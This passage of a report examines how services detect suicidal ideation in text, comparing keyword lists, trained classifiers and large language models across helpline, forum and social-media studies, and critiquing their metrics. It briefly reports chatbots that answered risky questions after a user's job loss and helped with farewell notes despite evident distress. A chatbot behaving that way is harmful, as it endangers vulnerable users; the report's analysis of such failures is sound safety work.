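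Responsible Data's *Mental health-related alerts from Twitter* (2016) adds that Radar at first let only organisations opt out. After complaints, Samaritans let individuals opt out too, but they had to contact the charity to do so. Responsible Data also criticises the assumption that a negative tweet is a cry for help. Many people with mental health problems used Twitter to express how they felt at that moment, and did not expect an alert to draw anyone's attention to their tweets.

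### When writers change their words

Restricting a word can lead people to write it differently. In 2012 Instagram stopped showing search results for some popular tags that promoted eating disorders, and put warnings on others. Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn’t Help* (2016) describes a study of 2.5 million such posts from 2011 to 2014. The study found that people largely stopped using the banned tags but invented new spellings. The 17 moderated tags had an average of about 40 variants each, and one had 107.

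Posts with the new tags got 15% to 30% more likes and comments than posts with the originals. Their writers also mentioned self-harm, isolation and thoughts of suicide more often than the wider eating disorder community did. A detector that searched only for the original spellings would have missed some of the most worrying posts.

People play with spelling anyway, so the variants might have spread without the restrictions. Twitter provides a comparison because it did not restrict these tags. *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia: Characterizing Online Community Practices with Orthographic Variation* (2017) reports that 51.9% of the Instagram posts contained at least one variant, against 15.0% of those on Twitter. Posting on Twitter also did not noticeably change after Instagram restricted the tags. The two networks have different users, but this is fairly good evidence that the restrictions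 caused much of the change on Instagram.

Some substitute terms are harder to detect than a new spelling. Moreno, Ton and colleagues (2016), in *Secret Society 123*, started from 201 Instagram posts about self-harm and identified 10 ambiguous tags, including ordinary words with no obvious connection to self-harm. Only a third of the tags brought up Instagram's content warning. Adding an ordinary word to a keyword list would catch more posts about self-harm, but it would also flag everyone who uses the word in its usual sense.

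A variant spelling doesn't prove that content is harmful either. *Safe Spaces or Toxic Places?* (2024) found misspelled tags on TikTok that led to videos about recovering from an eating disorder. The people posting them may have misspelled the tags so that a moderation system wouldn't hide helpful material.

"Unalive", a substitute for "dead" or "kill", shows how an invented word can spread beyond the place where it began. *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (2024) includes it among the invented words TikTok users post. In CKPGToday's *Online, 'unalive' means death or suicide*, the therapist Amber Samuels reports hearing clients say such words aloud. In the same article, the psychiatrist Steven Adelsheim describes young people using "unalive" flippantly. Adding the word to a keyword list will catch some disclosures that would otherwise be missed, but it will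 also flag more jokes. Someone has to keep checking which use is more common among the people whose messages the service screens.

### Languages the list does not cover

The seed phrases for each language should come from people who speak it, because a translated English list can miss that language's own idioms and indirect ways of talking about death. Negation rules may need rewriting too. Turkish and Japanese usually mark negation within the verb, so a rule that looks for a separate word like "not" before the listed phrase will often fail.

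Google's helpline notice has reached users unevenly. Google does not publish the triggers, so researchers test them with automated searches. Scherr, Haim and Arendt (2019), in *Equal access to online information?*, did this in 11 countries and found that some users were less likely than others to see the notice. Scherr, Arendt and Haim, in *Algorithms without frontiers?*, extended the work to 17 countries and 16 languages. They compared searches from 2017 with a later round and found that differences between languages had persisted.

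Researchers at Stanford noticed the same problem when Google showed suicide prevention results for English searches but not for Spanish ones. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Suicide prevention content in multiple languages on major platforms* compared three search terms across languages on Google, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram. Google may have closed some of these gaps since, so the findings may not match what it shows in 2026. They are still a reason to test every language separately, because testing only in English would not have revealed that the Spanish results were missing.

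### Why services still use keyword lists

Search terms still trigger alerts in 2026, including Instagram's notices to parents. Keyword filters also have a long history in school monitoring software.

Keyword lists are inexpensive and fast, and can run on an ordinary phone or computer without sending private messages to another company. A clinician can read the whole list, and staff can trace a false alarm to the phrase that caused it. If they remove the phrase, they can run the new list on old messages to see which alarms disappear. A list used as a first filter, as in Swaminathan and colleagues' telehealth system, also leaves far fewer messages for a slower model to score.

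A keyword list can also find people whom a questionnaire misses. NeuroFlow (2024), a US mental health software company, studied 425 users of its app whose journal entries its detector had flagged for suicidal ideation. According to Fierce Healthcare's *AI in action*, the detector used a keyword list, and clinicians reviewed the flagged entries.

The company checked whether these users had completed the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire with an item on suicidal thoughts, in the 30 days before the flag. It found that 19% had not, and that almost half of the other 81% had reported no suicidal ideation. NeuroFlow added the two groups together and concluded that 58% of the flagged users, or about 247 people, might not have come to anyone's attention without the detector.

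That is a good argument for reading journal entries as well as questionnaires, though there is reason for some caution about the 58%. NeuroFlow ran the study on its own product, and its chief medical officer co-wrote the paper. The PHQ-9 also asks only about the previous two weeks, so someone who truthfully reported no suicidal thoughts three weeks before the flag may have developed them since, and the questionnaire would have missed nothing. Some entries are also ambiguous. Healthcare Brew (2025) gives the company's example of a patient who writes "I really don't feel like being here today", which could express a wish to be dead or boredom with an appointment. A phone call from the care team is a reasonable way to find out.

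Like the alert log from the Kansas schools, the study covers only alarms, so we can't tell from it how many people the list missed. If all 425 were true cases, the list's sensitivity would be 85% if the app had 500 users with suicidal thoughts and 8.5% if it had 5,000. The 58% would be the same either way. NeuroFlow's software collects questionnaires as well as journal entries, so the company could at least count the users who reported suicidal thoughts on the PHQ-9 but never triggered the list.

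## Training a detector on examples, and where it fails

A keyword list gives all its phrases the same weight, and someone has to think of each one. A learned detector removes much of the guesswork about phrases, because a program works out from labeled example messages which features of the text go with each label. But people have to label hundreds or thousands of messages first.

### What each kind of model sees

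The simplest learned detectors see which words a message contains and how often. Many weight each word by tf-idf, the same kind of formula that Bejan and colleagues used to make rarer terms count for more. A logistic regression then adds up the evidence and turns the total into a probability:

total = baseline + sum of (learned weight × amount) for every word

probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−total))

Suppose training has produced a baseline of −3 and weights of 2 for "die", 0.5 for "want" and −1.5 for "homework", and that each word counts as 1. "I want to die" has a total of −0.5 and a probability of 38%. "This homework makes me want to die" has a total of −2 and a probability of 12%. A keyword list containing "want to die" would flag both. The learned weights give the second message a lower score, but they also lower the score of a student in real danger who mentions homework.

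A model that only counts words ignores their order, so it gives "I want to die, not live" and "I want to live, not die" the same score. A model that also counts word sequences can distinguish them, because only the first contains "to die". Swaminathan and colleagues' telehealth model used sequences of up to five words. Most long sequences are so rare, however, that a model has few examples to learn from.

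Using word sequences instead of single words can bring only a small gain. *Novel Use of Natural Language Processing (NLP) to Predict Suicidal Ideation* (Cook, Progovac and colleagues, 2016) covered 1,453 adults in Madrid who had recently left hospital after harming themselves. Its models used answers to "how are you feeling today?" to predict which patients would report having no will to live. Single words gave a sensitivity of 56% and a precision of 61%, and three-word sequences gave 57% and 64%. About 58% of the participants reported such feelings at some point, so flagging everybody would have been nearly as precise. A model that used answers to set questions about sleep, mood and similar matters had a sensitivity of 76% and a precision of 73%.

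A pretrained language model starts with much more knowledge of language because its developers have already trained it on a huge amount of text, for example by having it fill in hidden words. It represents each word as a list of numbers that depends on the words around it, so "die" gets different numbers in "I want to die" and "my phone is about to die". Fine-tuning then adjusts the model on labelled messages. Phrases with similar meanings tend to get similar numbers, so a fine-tuned model can recognise a phrase that was not in its labelled examples. One crisis message that the telehealth keyword filter missed contained "tired of being alive", the sort of phrase such a model has a good chance of catching.

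Much of the published research uses models of this kind. Holmes and colleagues reviewed work up to February 2024 and found that 35 of the 43 studies used some version of BERT, a language model Google released in 2018.

A large language model can work from instructions alone. A service could ask it to apply the labelling rule from earlier in this report to each message. If the service later decides to count worries about a friend, it can edit the rule without labelling a new training set. The service still needs labelled messages to find out how many errors the model makes.

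### One crisis service's conversations, read twice

The most informative comparison on helpline data comes from SafeUT, a crisis chat service that covered Utah, Idaho and Nevada. Broadbent and colleagues used 5,992 of its conversations from June 2020 to April 2021. After each one, the counsellor, a clinical social worker, had rated the client's suicide risk. The researchers combined the moderate, high and emergency ratings into one "higher risk" category, which included 14.7% of conversations.

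They trained one model on counts of words and word pairs. The other, which they call the neural model, used RoBERTa, a language model related to BERT. They first trained RoBERTa further on 120,000 unlabelled SafeUT conversations, then trained a smaller network on top of it to predict the counsellors' ratings.

| | Word-count model | Neural model |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 39.5% | 62.0% |
| Specificity | 97.8% | 92.9% |
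| Precision | 75.6% | 59.5% |
| AUC | 0.88 | 0.90 |

These percentages imply that the test set had about 86 higher-risk conversations. The word-count model missed 52 of them and raised 11 false alarms. The researchers trained the neural model five times and examined the errors of one version, which missed 32 and raised 33 false alarms. That version caught 20 more of these conversations than the word-count model but also raised 22 more false alarms.

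That is a good trade for a crisis service, but it does not show that the neural model understands the conversations much better. The AUCs are almost equal, so the two models rank conversations almost equally well. The word-count model would probably have caught many of the 20 with a lower threshold.

Four reviewers then read all 65 of the neural model's errors. Of the 32 misses, 24 (75%) contained some discussion of suicidality, but in 20 the client's problem had largely been resolved by the end. The reviewers judged 15 of the 32 to be lower risk, which matched the model's classification rather than the counsellor's. Of the 33 false alarms, 20 (60.6%) contained signs of suicidality. According to the paper's table, the reviewers considered 13 of the 33 higher risk, but according to its text only 40% were lower risk, which would leave about 20 at higher risk.

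Some of the model's errors look like errors in the labels. Counsellors often handle several chats at once and may forget to record a risk. They may also know things that aren't in the text, such as the client's earlier contacts with the service. And the label sums up the whole conversation, so two counsellors could reasonably give different ratings to a client who disclosed suicidal thoughts but felt better an hour later.

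If the reviewers were right every time, and the lower figure of 13 is correct, the model's sensitivity would rise from 63% to about 80%. I would not rely on the 80% figure, because the reviewers read only the conversations on which the model and the counsellor disagreed, so their corrections could only improve the model's score. Nobody checked the conversations that both had rated as lower risk, and both may have missed some people at higher risk there.

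The number of false alarms and misses also depends on how a true case is defined. A service that wants to find anyone disclosing suicidal thoughts might count many of those 20 "false alarms" as correct. It would also count more misses, since a counsellor can rate a conversation as lower risk even when the client has disclosed such thoughts.

Broadbent and colleagues also plotted how the neural model's risk estimate changed from message to message in three conversations. In one that the model missed, the estimate was high while the client was talking about suicide and fell during casual conversation at the end. A live detector could avoid that kind of miss by raising the alarm as soon as the estimate crosses the threshold, without waiting for the final one.

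### Putting urgent people first

A helpline has to order its queue before a counsellor joins. Broadbent and colleagues' model used whole conversations, including the counsellor's questions, so its results do not show how well it would order a queue. The researchers suggest using such a model alongside the counsellor's assessment, where it could catch risks a busy counsellor had not recorded.

Crisis Text Line has used learned models to order its queue for years. Swaminathan and colleagues quote the service's figures, in which one model for suicidal risk and another for ongoing self-harm had a combined sensitivity of 89%. The median wait for high-risk texters fell from 8 minutes to 3, and the 75th percentile fell from 35 minutes to 11. The drop in long waits is probably more valuable. But moving some people forward makes others wait longer, and these figures don't measure that delay.

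The telehealth system's faster responses depended on staff as well as software. The program checked for new messages every ten minutes and posted flagged ones after a median of 8 to 11 minutes. Crisis specialists then usually dealt with the post within about a minute. A service that installed the same model but had nobody watching the channel would not respond as quickly. The study had no comparison group and did not measure whether faster replies led to fewer hospital visits or suicide attempts.

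The researchers trained the final telehealth model on only 1,202 labelled messages, but examples of crises were hard to find. They first labelled a random sample of 596 messages that had passed the keyword filter, and only 17 were crises. They then labelled 606 messages from the weeks before recorded crises, and 365 were crises.

Its live sensitivity of 97.5% is probably a little too high. The researchers counted an unflagged message as harmless unless staff reported it as a crisis, so a crisis that both the model and the staff overlooked would have counted as a success.

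Forum moderators face a problem similar to that of helplines, since some posts need an immediate reply and many need none. *Improving Moderator Responsiveness in Online Peer Support Through Automated Triage* describes a system for ReachOut.com, an Australian youth mental health service. The system labels each post green, amber, red or crisis. Moderators can leave green posts to the community and wait to see whether other users answer the amber ones. Red and crisis posts need a reply as soon as possible. A list beside the forum shows the amber, red and crisis posts that no moderator has answered.

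### A model and a moderator in the same chat

The largest recent study of people and a model working together is *Effectiveness of Hybrid AI and Human Suicide Detection Within Digital Peer Support* (2026). It covers 169,181 group chats from 2024 on Supportiv, a US service where a moderator sits in on every chat. Everyone who wrote it works or used to work for Supportiv.

Supportiv fine-tuned a RoBERTa model on messages that experts had labelled, giving priority to messages the model was unsure about. When the model flags a message, the moderator decides whether to ask the user directly about suicide. The company treated the moderator's judgment as the correct answer.

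| | Moderator found suicidal thoughts | Moderator did not |
|---|---|---|
| Model flagged | 12,602 | 14,735 |
| Model did not flag | 1,799 | 140,666 |

Sensitivity was 87.5%, specificity 90.5% and precision 46.1%. The company accepted the extra false alarms to miss fewer people, which is reasonable when a moderator is already present and can check by asking a question.

The model's true sensitivity is probably lower than 87.5%, because the moderators saw its alerts before they made their judgments. If an alert prompted a moderator to ask a question they would not otherwise have asked, the resulting disclosure counted as a success for the model. If both the model and the moderator missed a suicidal user, the case counted as a correct "no". A fairer test would have moderators judge a sample of chats without seeing the alerts.

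The paper also reports that the model flagged 81% of active cases before the moderator acted, and that moderators began the risk assessment an average of 71 seconds after the flag. The assessment began only once a moderator had read the message, thought about it and typed a question. The moderator may have noticed the danger much earlier, so the 71 seconds don't measure how much time the model saved.

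Two of the paper's statements could mislead a buyer. It concludes that users the model did not flag "truly did not have SI" (suicidal ideation), although its own figures include 1,799 who did. It also says that 3.19% of chats involved suicidal thoughts, but this is the number of cases divided by all user visits. The base rate in the test data was about 8.5%. At a base rate of 3.19%, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a precision of about 23%, half the reported figure.

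### Social media and the problem with accuracy

After Facebook found that matching simple phrases was inadequate, it trained a model on posts that users had reported as suicidal, and had staff review what the model flagged. The model could also use friends' comments, such as "Are you OK?", which a keyword search of the writer's own words would miss. But because the training examples come from people whose friends noticed something and told Facebook, the model may work less well for people whose distress gets no response.

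A model can be accurate overall and still miss many suicidal posts, as an early study of Weibo, a Chinese social network, shows. In *Detecting Suicidal Ideation in Chinese Microblogs with Psychological Lexicons*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2014) collected posts from 53 users who had died by suicide. They identified 614 suicidal posts and mixed them with 6,140 random posts from other users. The best of their six models was 94.0% accurate but missed 40% of the suicidal posts.

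A program that never raised an alarm would have been about 91% accurate on the same data. Another of the six models was 92.6% accurate but missed 73% of the suicidal posts. A difference of less than 1.5 percentage points in accuracy between this model and the one described above therefore hid a 33-point difference in sensitivity.

Even the 60% that the best model caught may be an overestimate. The suicidal posts all came from 53 people, and the researchers appear to have divided the data by post, so posts by the same person could be in both the training and the test data. The model may have learned to recognise some of those people's habits. It also used the time of posting and whether a post was original. Nearly 40% of the suicidal posts appeared between 11 p.m. and 6 a.m., compared with 13% of the others. Posting at night may be a real sign of distress, but a model that relies on it will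 tend to give higher scores to night-shift workers.

Shared tasks allow a fairer comparison because research teams test their systems on the same data. CLPsych, a workshop on computational linguistics and clinical psychology, ran one in 2016 with ReachOut.com posts and the same four colours. The organisers left green posts out of the main average, so that teams could not get a high score mainly by recognising harmless posts.

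The eRisk tasks, which began in 2017 and have covered depression and self-harm, also penalise late detection. A system receives a user's posts in order and can raise an alarm at any point. In the early scoring rule, a miss costs 1, and the cost of a correct alarm depends on how many posts the system has read:

cost of a correct alarm = 1 − 1 ÷ (1 + e^(posts read − deadline))

With a deadline of 50 posts, the penalty for a correct alarm is less than 0.01 after 45 posts, 0.5 after 50, and more than 0.99 after 55. Penalising delay makes sense, since an alarm that comes too late may not help. But this rule treats an alarm after 55 posts as almost worthless, which is hard to justify if the person is still alive and in distress. It also measures delay in posts instead of hours, although one user might write 50 posts in a night and another might take a year.

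### Do large language models do better?

Several recent studies have tested large language models and simpler methods on the same texts. In the widest comparison, *Text Psychometrics*, Low, Mair and colleagues (2026) tried to identify the main issue, such as suicide, bullying or an eating disorder, in Crisis Text Line conversations and Reddit posts. Their best simple method used the Suicide Risk Lexicon, a word list covering 49 risk factors, and learned from labelled examples how much weight to give each factor.

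*Large Language Models and Text Embeddings for Detecting Depression and Suicide* used narratives written by patients. *Supervised Learning and Large Language Model Benchmarks on Mental Health Datasets* looked for high-risk posts on Chinese social media. The last row of the table comes from Bloom and colleagues' study of adolescents' phones.

| Texts | Measure | Simpler method | Large language model |
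|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis Text Line conversations | AUC | 0.86 (word list with learned weights) | 0.82 (Gemma 7B, instructions only) |
| Reddit posts | AUC | 0.93 (word list with learned weights) | 0.91 (GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, instructions only) |
| Patients' narratives | AUC | 0.74 (small network trained on text embeddings) | 0.73 (best model, instructions only) |
| Chinese social media posts | F1 | 0.83 (fine-tuned BERT) | 0.78 (fine-tuned GPT-3.5) |
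| Adolescents' phone entries | F1 | 0.68 (keyword list made for adolescents) | 0.51 (GPT-4o mini, a few examples) |

The simpler method does better in every row, but some of the differences are too small to matter. For the patients' narratives, the large model's score falls well within the small network's plausible range of 0.67 to 0.81. The first two rows are averages over many issues, so they may not hold for suicide.

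The Reddit result may also understate the large models' performance. Low and colleagues' program could not read the format of about 3% of the models' answers, and it gave those cases random scores. If GPT-4o and Gemini failed that often, the random scores would have lowered their AUC by 0.02 to 0.03, enough to explain the whole gap. A service could fix the problem by asking the model again.

All the large models in the table date from early 2025 or before. I expect large models from late 2026 to do better, but a service should test that on its own messages before paying for one.

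Low and colleagues' results are more useful for deciding how many messages to label. The word list had an AUC of 0.84 with 100 labelled Reddit posts for each issue, and 0.88 with 300. The large models reached 0.91 with no labelled posts, and the word list needed more than 300 per issue to overtake them. A new service with few labelled messages could therefore start with a large model and train a cheaper one later.

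Privacy may limit the choice of model. Low and colleagues sent only public Reddit posts to OpenAI's and Google's models. For the crisis conversations, they used Gemma, a smaller model they could run on their own secure computers. The 7-billion-parameter version did fairly well, but the 2-billion-parameter version had an AUC of only 0.61.

Better language models help less when the task is to predict what someone will do. *Comparative Evaluation of Pretrained Large Language Models for Suicide Risk Prediction* used US veterans' clinical notes to predict suicide over periods of up to 270 days. Replacing word counts with features from language models improved AUC by about 1% on average among patients already classed as high risk. For the longest period, a model using word counts had the best score of any text-only model, at 0.63.

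### Reliance on familiar words

Learned detectors can depend on a few common phrases almost as heavily as keyword lists do. A phrase that occurs in one of every 200 disclosures has little influence on training. A model that misses every disclosure containing it loses only half a percentage point of sensitivity, so the problem barely shows in the test score, even if the phrase is an obvious cry for help.

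Low and colleagues also tested their models on words and phrases that clinicians had judged to be clear signs of each issue. A model built on LIWC, a widely used general word list, had a respectable AUC of 0.82 on the Crisis Text Line conversations, but it recognised only 77% of these phrases on average, and 40% for its worst issue. In the Reddit version of the test, GPT-4o recognised 94% and Gemini 91%. The Suicide Risk Lexicon did best, at 98% to 99%, which is not surprising because the test phrases came from it. Any service can run a check like this in an afternoon and find gaps that a random test set may miss.

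In a second experiment, Low and colleagues tried to predict which suicidal texters would need emergency services. Mentions of lethal means were the strongest predictor, partly because of how they chose the two groups they compared. Counsellors ask suicidal texters about plans, means and timing. The emergency group had all three, and the comparison group had none. The experiment left out texters with a plan but no immediate danger, who are probably the hardest to classify and the ones for whom a supervisor would most want a second opinion.

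A model trained on a small dataset can also associate risk with words that have nothing to do with it. In Cook and colleagues' study, the ten words most strongly linked to suicidal ideation included the Spanish for "restrooms", "we work" and "I pronounce". The list also included "monotony" and "harassed", which make more sense, but a clinician would have trouble defending it as a whole.

In *Identification of suicidal behavior among psychiatrically hospitalized adolescents using natural language processing*, Carson, Mullin and colleagues (2019) trained a model to identify which patients had attempted suicide in the past year. They had records for only 73 patients, from which their software extracted 11,806 medical concepts. With so many concepts and so few patients, some concepts will correlate with past attempts by chance. In cross-validation, which repeatedly tests a model on patients left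 out of its training, the model classified 42% of patients correctly, while answering "no attempt" every time would have been right for 63%.

### New platforms, other groups and later months

A model trained in one place may do badly in another, where people write differently and the base rate is different. The models that Ernala and colleagues trained on stand-in labels are an extreme example, and the older keyword lists that Bloom and colleagues tried on adolescents' phones are a milder one.

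The Supportiv paper compares its results with those of similar studies, which reported precision of 70% to 90% and miss rates of 3% to 9%. In live use, Supportiv's precision was 46% and its miss rate was 13%. Differences in data, labels and thresholds contribute to the gap, so the comparison is not a clean test of how well detectors transfer to new settings. It is still a reason not to budget for staff on the basis of published precision.

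There is much less evidence about differences between groups of users. A model trained on few examples of a dialect is likely to misclassify some of its expressions, and Low and colleagues cite research showing that the language associated with depression varies by race. They also warn that a model trained on Western social media may misclassify people who express distress indirectly or describe it as physical pain. But few suicide detection studies can measure these differences. Broadbent and colleagues had no demographic data, and 69% of Supportiv's users did not give their gender.

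Swaminathan and colleagues checked sensitivity among patients aged 18 to 21, partly because young people use different slang. It was 98%, the same as for everyone, but this group sent only about 40 crisis messages during the month, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 87% to almost 100%. For a smaller group, such as speakers of a minority language, a service might need a year or more of messages to make a useful estimate of the miss rate. Until then, people who know how that group talks about distress can at least write test messages.

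Detectors can also get worse over time, which engineers call drift. New slang appears, users change, and an event such as a pandemic can alter what people write about. The telehealth model still performed well in October 2022, six months after the last of its training messages, but its daily sensitivity ranged from 89% to 100% and its daily precision from 48% to 85%. Some of that variation is chance, since a typical day had fewer than 20 crises, so a service could easily mistake a single bad day for drift.

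Six months is also a short test period. Low and colleagues left out Crisis Text Line conversations from 2020 and 2021 because the pandemic had changed what people wrote about. Broadbent and colleagues took all their training and test conversations from the same eleven months within those two years. Their model may work just as well on later conversations, but they didn't test it on any.

Supportiv deals with drift by monitoring the model's errors and retraining it on them. A service also needs people to read a regular sample of unflagged messages to find crises the model missed. If the service uses a large model that works from instructions, it should repeat its tests whenever the supplier replaces the model, since the same instructions may then produce different alarms.

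## Catching distress that is hinted at, builds up slowly or is denied

A detector has a fair chance of catching someone who writes "I want to end my life", but many people with suicidal thoughts never say so that plainly to anyone. *Disclosure of suicidal ideation and behaviours* (2023), a meta-analysis by Hallford and colleagues, pooled 94 studies with just over a million participants who had thought about, planned or attempted suicide. On average, 45.9% of them had told another person.

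The studies varied so much that this average is a poor guide to any particular group. The prediction interval, the range in which the result of a similar new study would probably fall, runs from 12% to 82%. Removing outliers narrowed it to between 36% and 56%, but this left only 33 of the 94 studies, and dropping the studies that disagree most would narrow any range. *Predictors and patterns of suicidal ideation disclosures among American adults* also points out that most of the data come from the United States and Europe.

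The figure also depends on the period measured. In Healthed's *Most people thinking about suicide don't tell anyone*, one of the researchers puts it at 38% for thoughts or behaviour in the past month, which is more useful to a service that wants to find people who are struggling now.

Both figures count only what people told other people, so neither is an upper limit on what a detector can catch. Chatterjee (2026), in *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT*, describes a 29-year-old woman who told the chatbot about her suicidal thoughts before her death but kept them from her therapist, her parents and her best friend. A study that relied on what those people knew would have recorded no disclosure. Hallford and colleagues also found higher rates of disclosure in online writing than in speech.

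*Characteristics Associated with Non-Disclosure of Suicidal Ideation in Adults*, a Dutch study, found that 48% of adults with suicidal thoughts had told nobody. They were less likely than those who had told someone to have frequent suicidal thoughts or severe distress, but more likely to have few social contacts.

### What a denial is worth

Some people at risk of suicide deny having suicidal thoughts when a clinician asks. *Risk Factors Proximate to Suicide and Suicide Risk Assessment* (2018) examined clinicians' observations of 157 patients in the 30 days before they died by suicide. Two-thirds had denied suicidal thoughts when a clinician last asked, and half of those who denied them died within two days. Their recorded diagnoses, symptoms and circumstances were much the same as those of patients who had said yes.

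That study cannot show how often a "no" is false, because everyone in it died. *Association between suicidal ideation and suicide* (McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues, 2019) pooled 71 studies that compared people who later died by suicide with people who did not. Of those who died, 41% had expressed suicidal thoughts at an earlier assessment, against 14% of the others. Among people outside psychiatric care, the shares were 22% and 4%. A "no" is therefore somewhat reassuring, but most of the people who died had not expressed suicidal thoughts when assessed.

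Some people who deny suicidal thoughts are telling the truth at the time. McHugh and colleagues' cohort studies followed people for an average of nine years, which is long enough for an honest "no" to stop being true. An answer can also stop being true within weeks. For *Understanding why patients may not report suicidal ideation*, Richards, Whiteside and colleagues interviewed 26 people who had reported no suicidal thoughts on the PHQ-9 questionnaire and then attempted suicide within 60 days. Some had feared what would happen if they answered truthfully, but others had not been suicidal when they filled in the form. Reading the second group's answers more carefully could not have revealed suicidal thoughts that they did not yet have.

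*How Common is Recent Denial of Suicidal Ideation* (Obegi, 2021) reviewed 22 papers and found that about half of people with suicidal thoughts deny them in interviews. About half of those who died by suicide had denied such thoughts in their last week or month, so the two-thirds denial rate among the 157 patients is somewhat high.

### Six kinds of hint

An indirect disclosure is a sign of suicidal thoughts that does not name suicide or self-harm. The table lists six kinds, each with an invented example and a harmless explanation for it. The last kind does not always fit the definition, because the writer may mention suicide in order to deny thinking about it.

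| Kind | Example | Harmless explanation | What a detector would need to see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive wish | "If tomorrow just didn't come, that would suit me." | The writer dreads an exam | What the phrase means, and what is due tomorrow |
| Feeling a burden | "They'd all have an easier life without me here." | A grown-up son is about to move out | Who "they" are, and whether "here" means the house |
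| Farewell or gift | "The guitar's yours now. Play it for me sometimes." | The writer is moving abroad | The reason for the gift |
| Practical request after bad news | "They let me go this morning after 19 years. Can you help me make a list of my passwords for my wife?" | The couple are sorting out their bills | Both sentences together |
| Hints over many turns | Message 4: "Not sleeping much." Message 31: "I've quit the choir." Message 58: "Don't book me for anything in spring." | The writer has a new job with night shifts | All three messages, in order |
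| Denial alongside warning signs | "I'm not suicidal, so please don't fuss. I've written to everyone and I feel calm at last." | A long family quarrel is over | The denial and the warning signs, weighed separately |

Recognising passive wishes to die and talk of being a burden is mostly a language problem, and a model trained on many ways of expressing the same idea can often do it. But it can still misinterpret what someone says. Hanson, in *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, describes a tester who mentioned recent thoughts about death with no method or time in mind. The chatbot treated this as a philosophical question and offered no crisis resources.

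The message about the guitar is harder to assess because it doesn't include the reason for the gift, so even a perfect reader would have to guess or ask. The message about the lost job contains what a detector needs, but a system that scores one sentence at a time will register a job loss and a household chore, neither of which is alarming on its own.

Denials can mislead a detector. The negation rule described earlier would cancel the alarm on "I'm not suicidal" and ignore the letters. A learned detector may make the same mistake less visibly, because the phrase probably appeared mostly in harmless messages in its training data and so received a negative weight.

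Clinicians have a similar problem, and some want to rely less on what patients say about their intentions. Psychiatric Times' *Suicide Risk Assessment in Patients Denying Suicidal Intent* (2026) describes Suicide Crisis Syndrome, a proposed diagnosis for an acute state that clinicians can assess whether or not the patient admits to suicidal intent. Some evidence suggests that text can also help. *Detection of Suicidal Ideation in Clinical Interviews for Depression* analysed patients' answers in structured interviews and reported satisfactory detection of suicide risk even without the patients' disclosure of suicidal thoughts. In a structured interview, though, everyone answers the same questions, so the answers are much easier to compare than ordinary chat messages.

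### Tests with simulated users

Moore and colleagues (2025) ran an early test of the fourth kind of hint. They told chatbots about a lost job, then asked about places, a question that might suggest suicide risk after such news. Some chatbots simply answered the question. The result drew attention to the problem, but companies have since replaced the models tested, and a developer can easily train a model to pass one well-known example.

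Later tests use whole conversations. In May 2026, the company Mpathic published a benchmark of 300 role plays about suicide, each 10 to 15 turns long. Fifty licensed clinicians designed the role plays, according to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues*. Mpathic ran them on six major models, and trained clinicians scored the replies for helpful and harmful behaviour.

The models usually handled explicit risk well but did worse with subtle signs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest overall score, and GPT-5.2 was best at avoiding harmful replies. GeekWire reported that Gemini 2.5 Flash did well with obvious signs but was weaker on early, subtle ones. All three models have newer successors, so the ranking is little help in choosing a model in December 2026.

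Mpathic's chief executive argues that these subtle signs are obvious to human clinicians. The benchmark is not a good test of that claim, because clinicians wrote the signs into the role plays and knew they were there. Clinicians reading the same conversations without that knowledge would probably miss some. Mpathic also earns money advising the leading AI companies on this kind of risk, so it has an interest in showing that the problem is serious but fixable.

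In August 2026 the nonprofit Transluce published a much larger test. It simulated more than 50,000 conversations with users who had suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, and measured 14 kinds of behaviour. The test covered 77 model versions, according to Jordan News' *A Concerning Gap in AI Chatbots* (2026). Transluce made its simulated users more realistic by using patterns that OpenAI and Anthropic had found in real chats and shared in anonymised form.

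Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* reports that newer models rarely encouraged suicide outright, but most were too willing to help with farewell notes, suicide-related creative writing and similar tasks when the user's distress should have been apparent. Sarah Schwettmann, Transluce's chief scientist, partly blamed poor detection.

But missed distress cannot explain every failure. Transluce also found replies that urged the user to seek support and supplied the troubling material anyway. The model had apparently detected the distress in those cases, so a more sensitive detector would not have helped unless its alarm also changed what the model did next. To fix the problem, developers need to count these cases separately from those in which the model missed the distress.

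### One statement in a long conversation

Real conversations can run far beyond 15 turns. Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational trajectory degrades large language model detection of suicidal ideation*, tested whether models still detect suicidal thoughts after a lot of other text. They inserted 400 clinician-validated statements, some with suicidal ideation and some without, into five psychotherapy transcripts and three synthetic ones. A statement could appear at the start or after as many as 200 speaker turns. Forty-nine language models and eight clinicians did the same yes-or-no classification task. The researchers registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick favourable results afterwards.

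F1 fell in every family of models as conversations got longer. Larger and newer models scored higher, but their scores also fell. The clinicians averaged 0.86 both at the start and after 200 turns, but eight of the nine proprietary models still scored higher than the clinicians at 200 turns.

For a service choosing a detector, the score at 200 turns matters more than how far it has fallen. A model that drops from excellent to good is still preferable, at least on this task, to a reader who stays slightly below good throughout. Because of the decline, a model's score on short messages will overstate how well it does in long chats. The clinicians' average is less certain than the models' scores because it comes from only eight people.

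Kalinich and colleagues took 12 of the best models to 1,500 turns with different kinds of preceding conversation, and found that the content explained the changes in F1 better than length alone. F1 dropped most after adversarial text. In therapy conversations, repeating the instructions raised F1 by a median of 0.12 and recovered a median of 89% of the loss. After adversarial text, it raised F1 by 0.08 and recovered only 38%. A reminder adds only a few words and needs no extra data about the user, so a service with long conversations should probably try it first.

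An F1 score doesn't show how many errors were misses and how many were false alarms. If half of the 400 statements contain suicidal ideation, the clinicians' F1 of 0.86 could come from 40 misses and 12 false alarms, or from 14 misses and about 46 false alarms.

A falling F1 is just as ambiguous, because after pages of distressing talk a model might miss more suicidal statements or flag more harmless ones.

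The test also differs from the choir example in the table. Each inserted statement either contained suicidal ideation or did not, so a model could succeed by noticing one sentence among many. The person in the choir example never writes such a sentence and gives only three faint hints over 58 messages. A model that is very good at spotting a single sentence may be poor at picking up hints like these.

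### Showing the detector the whole conversation

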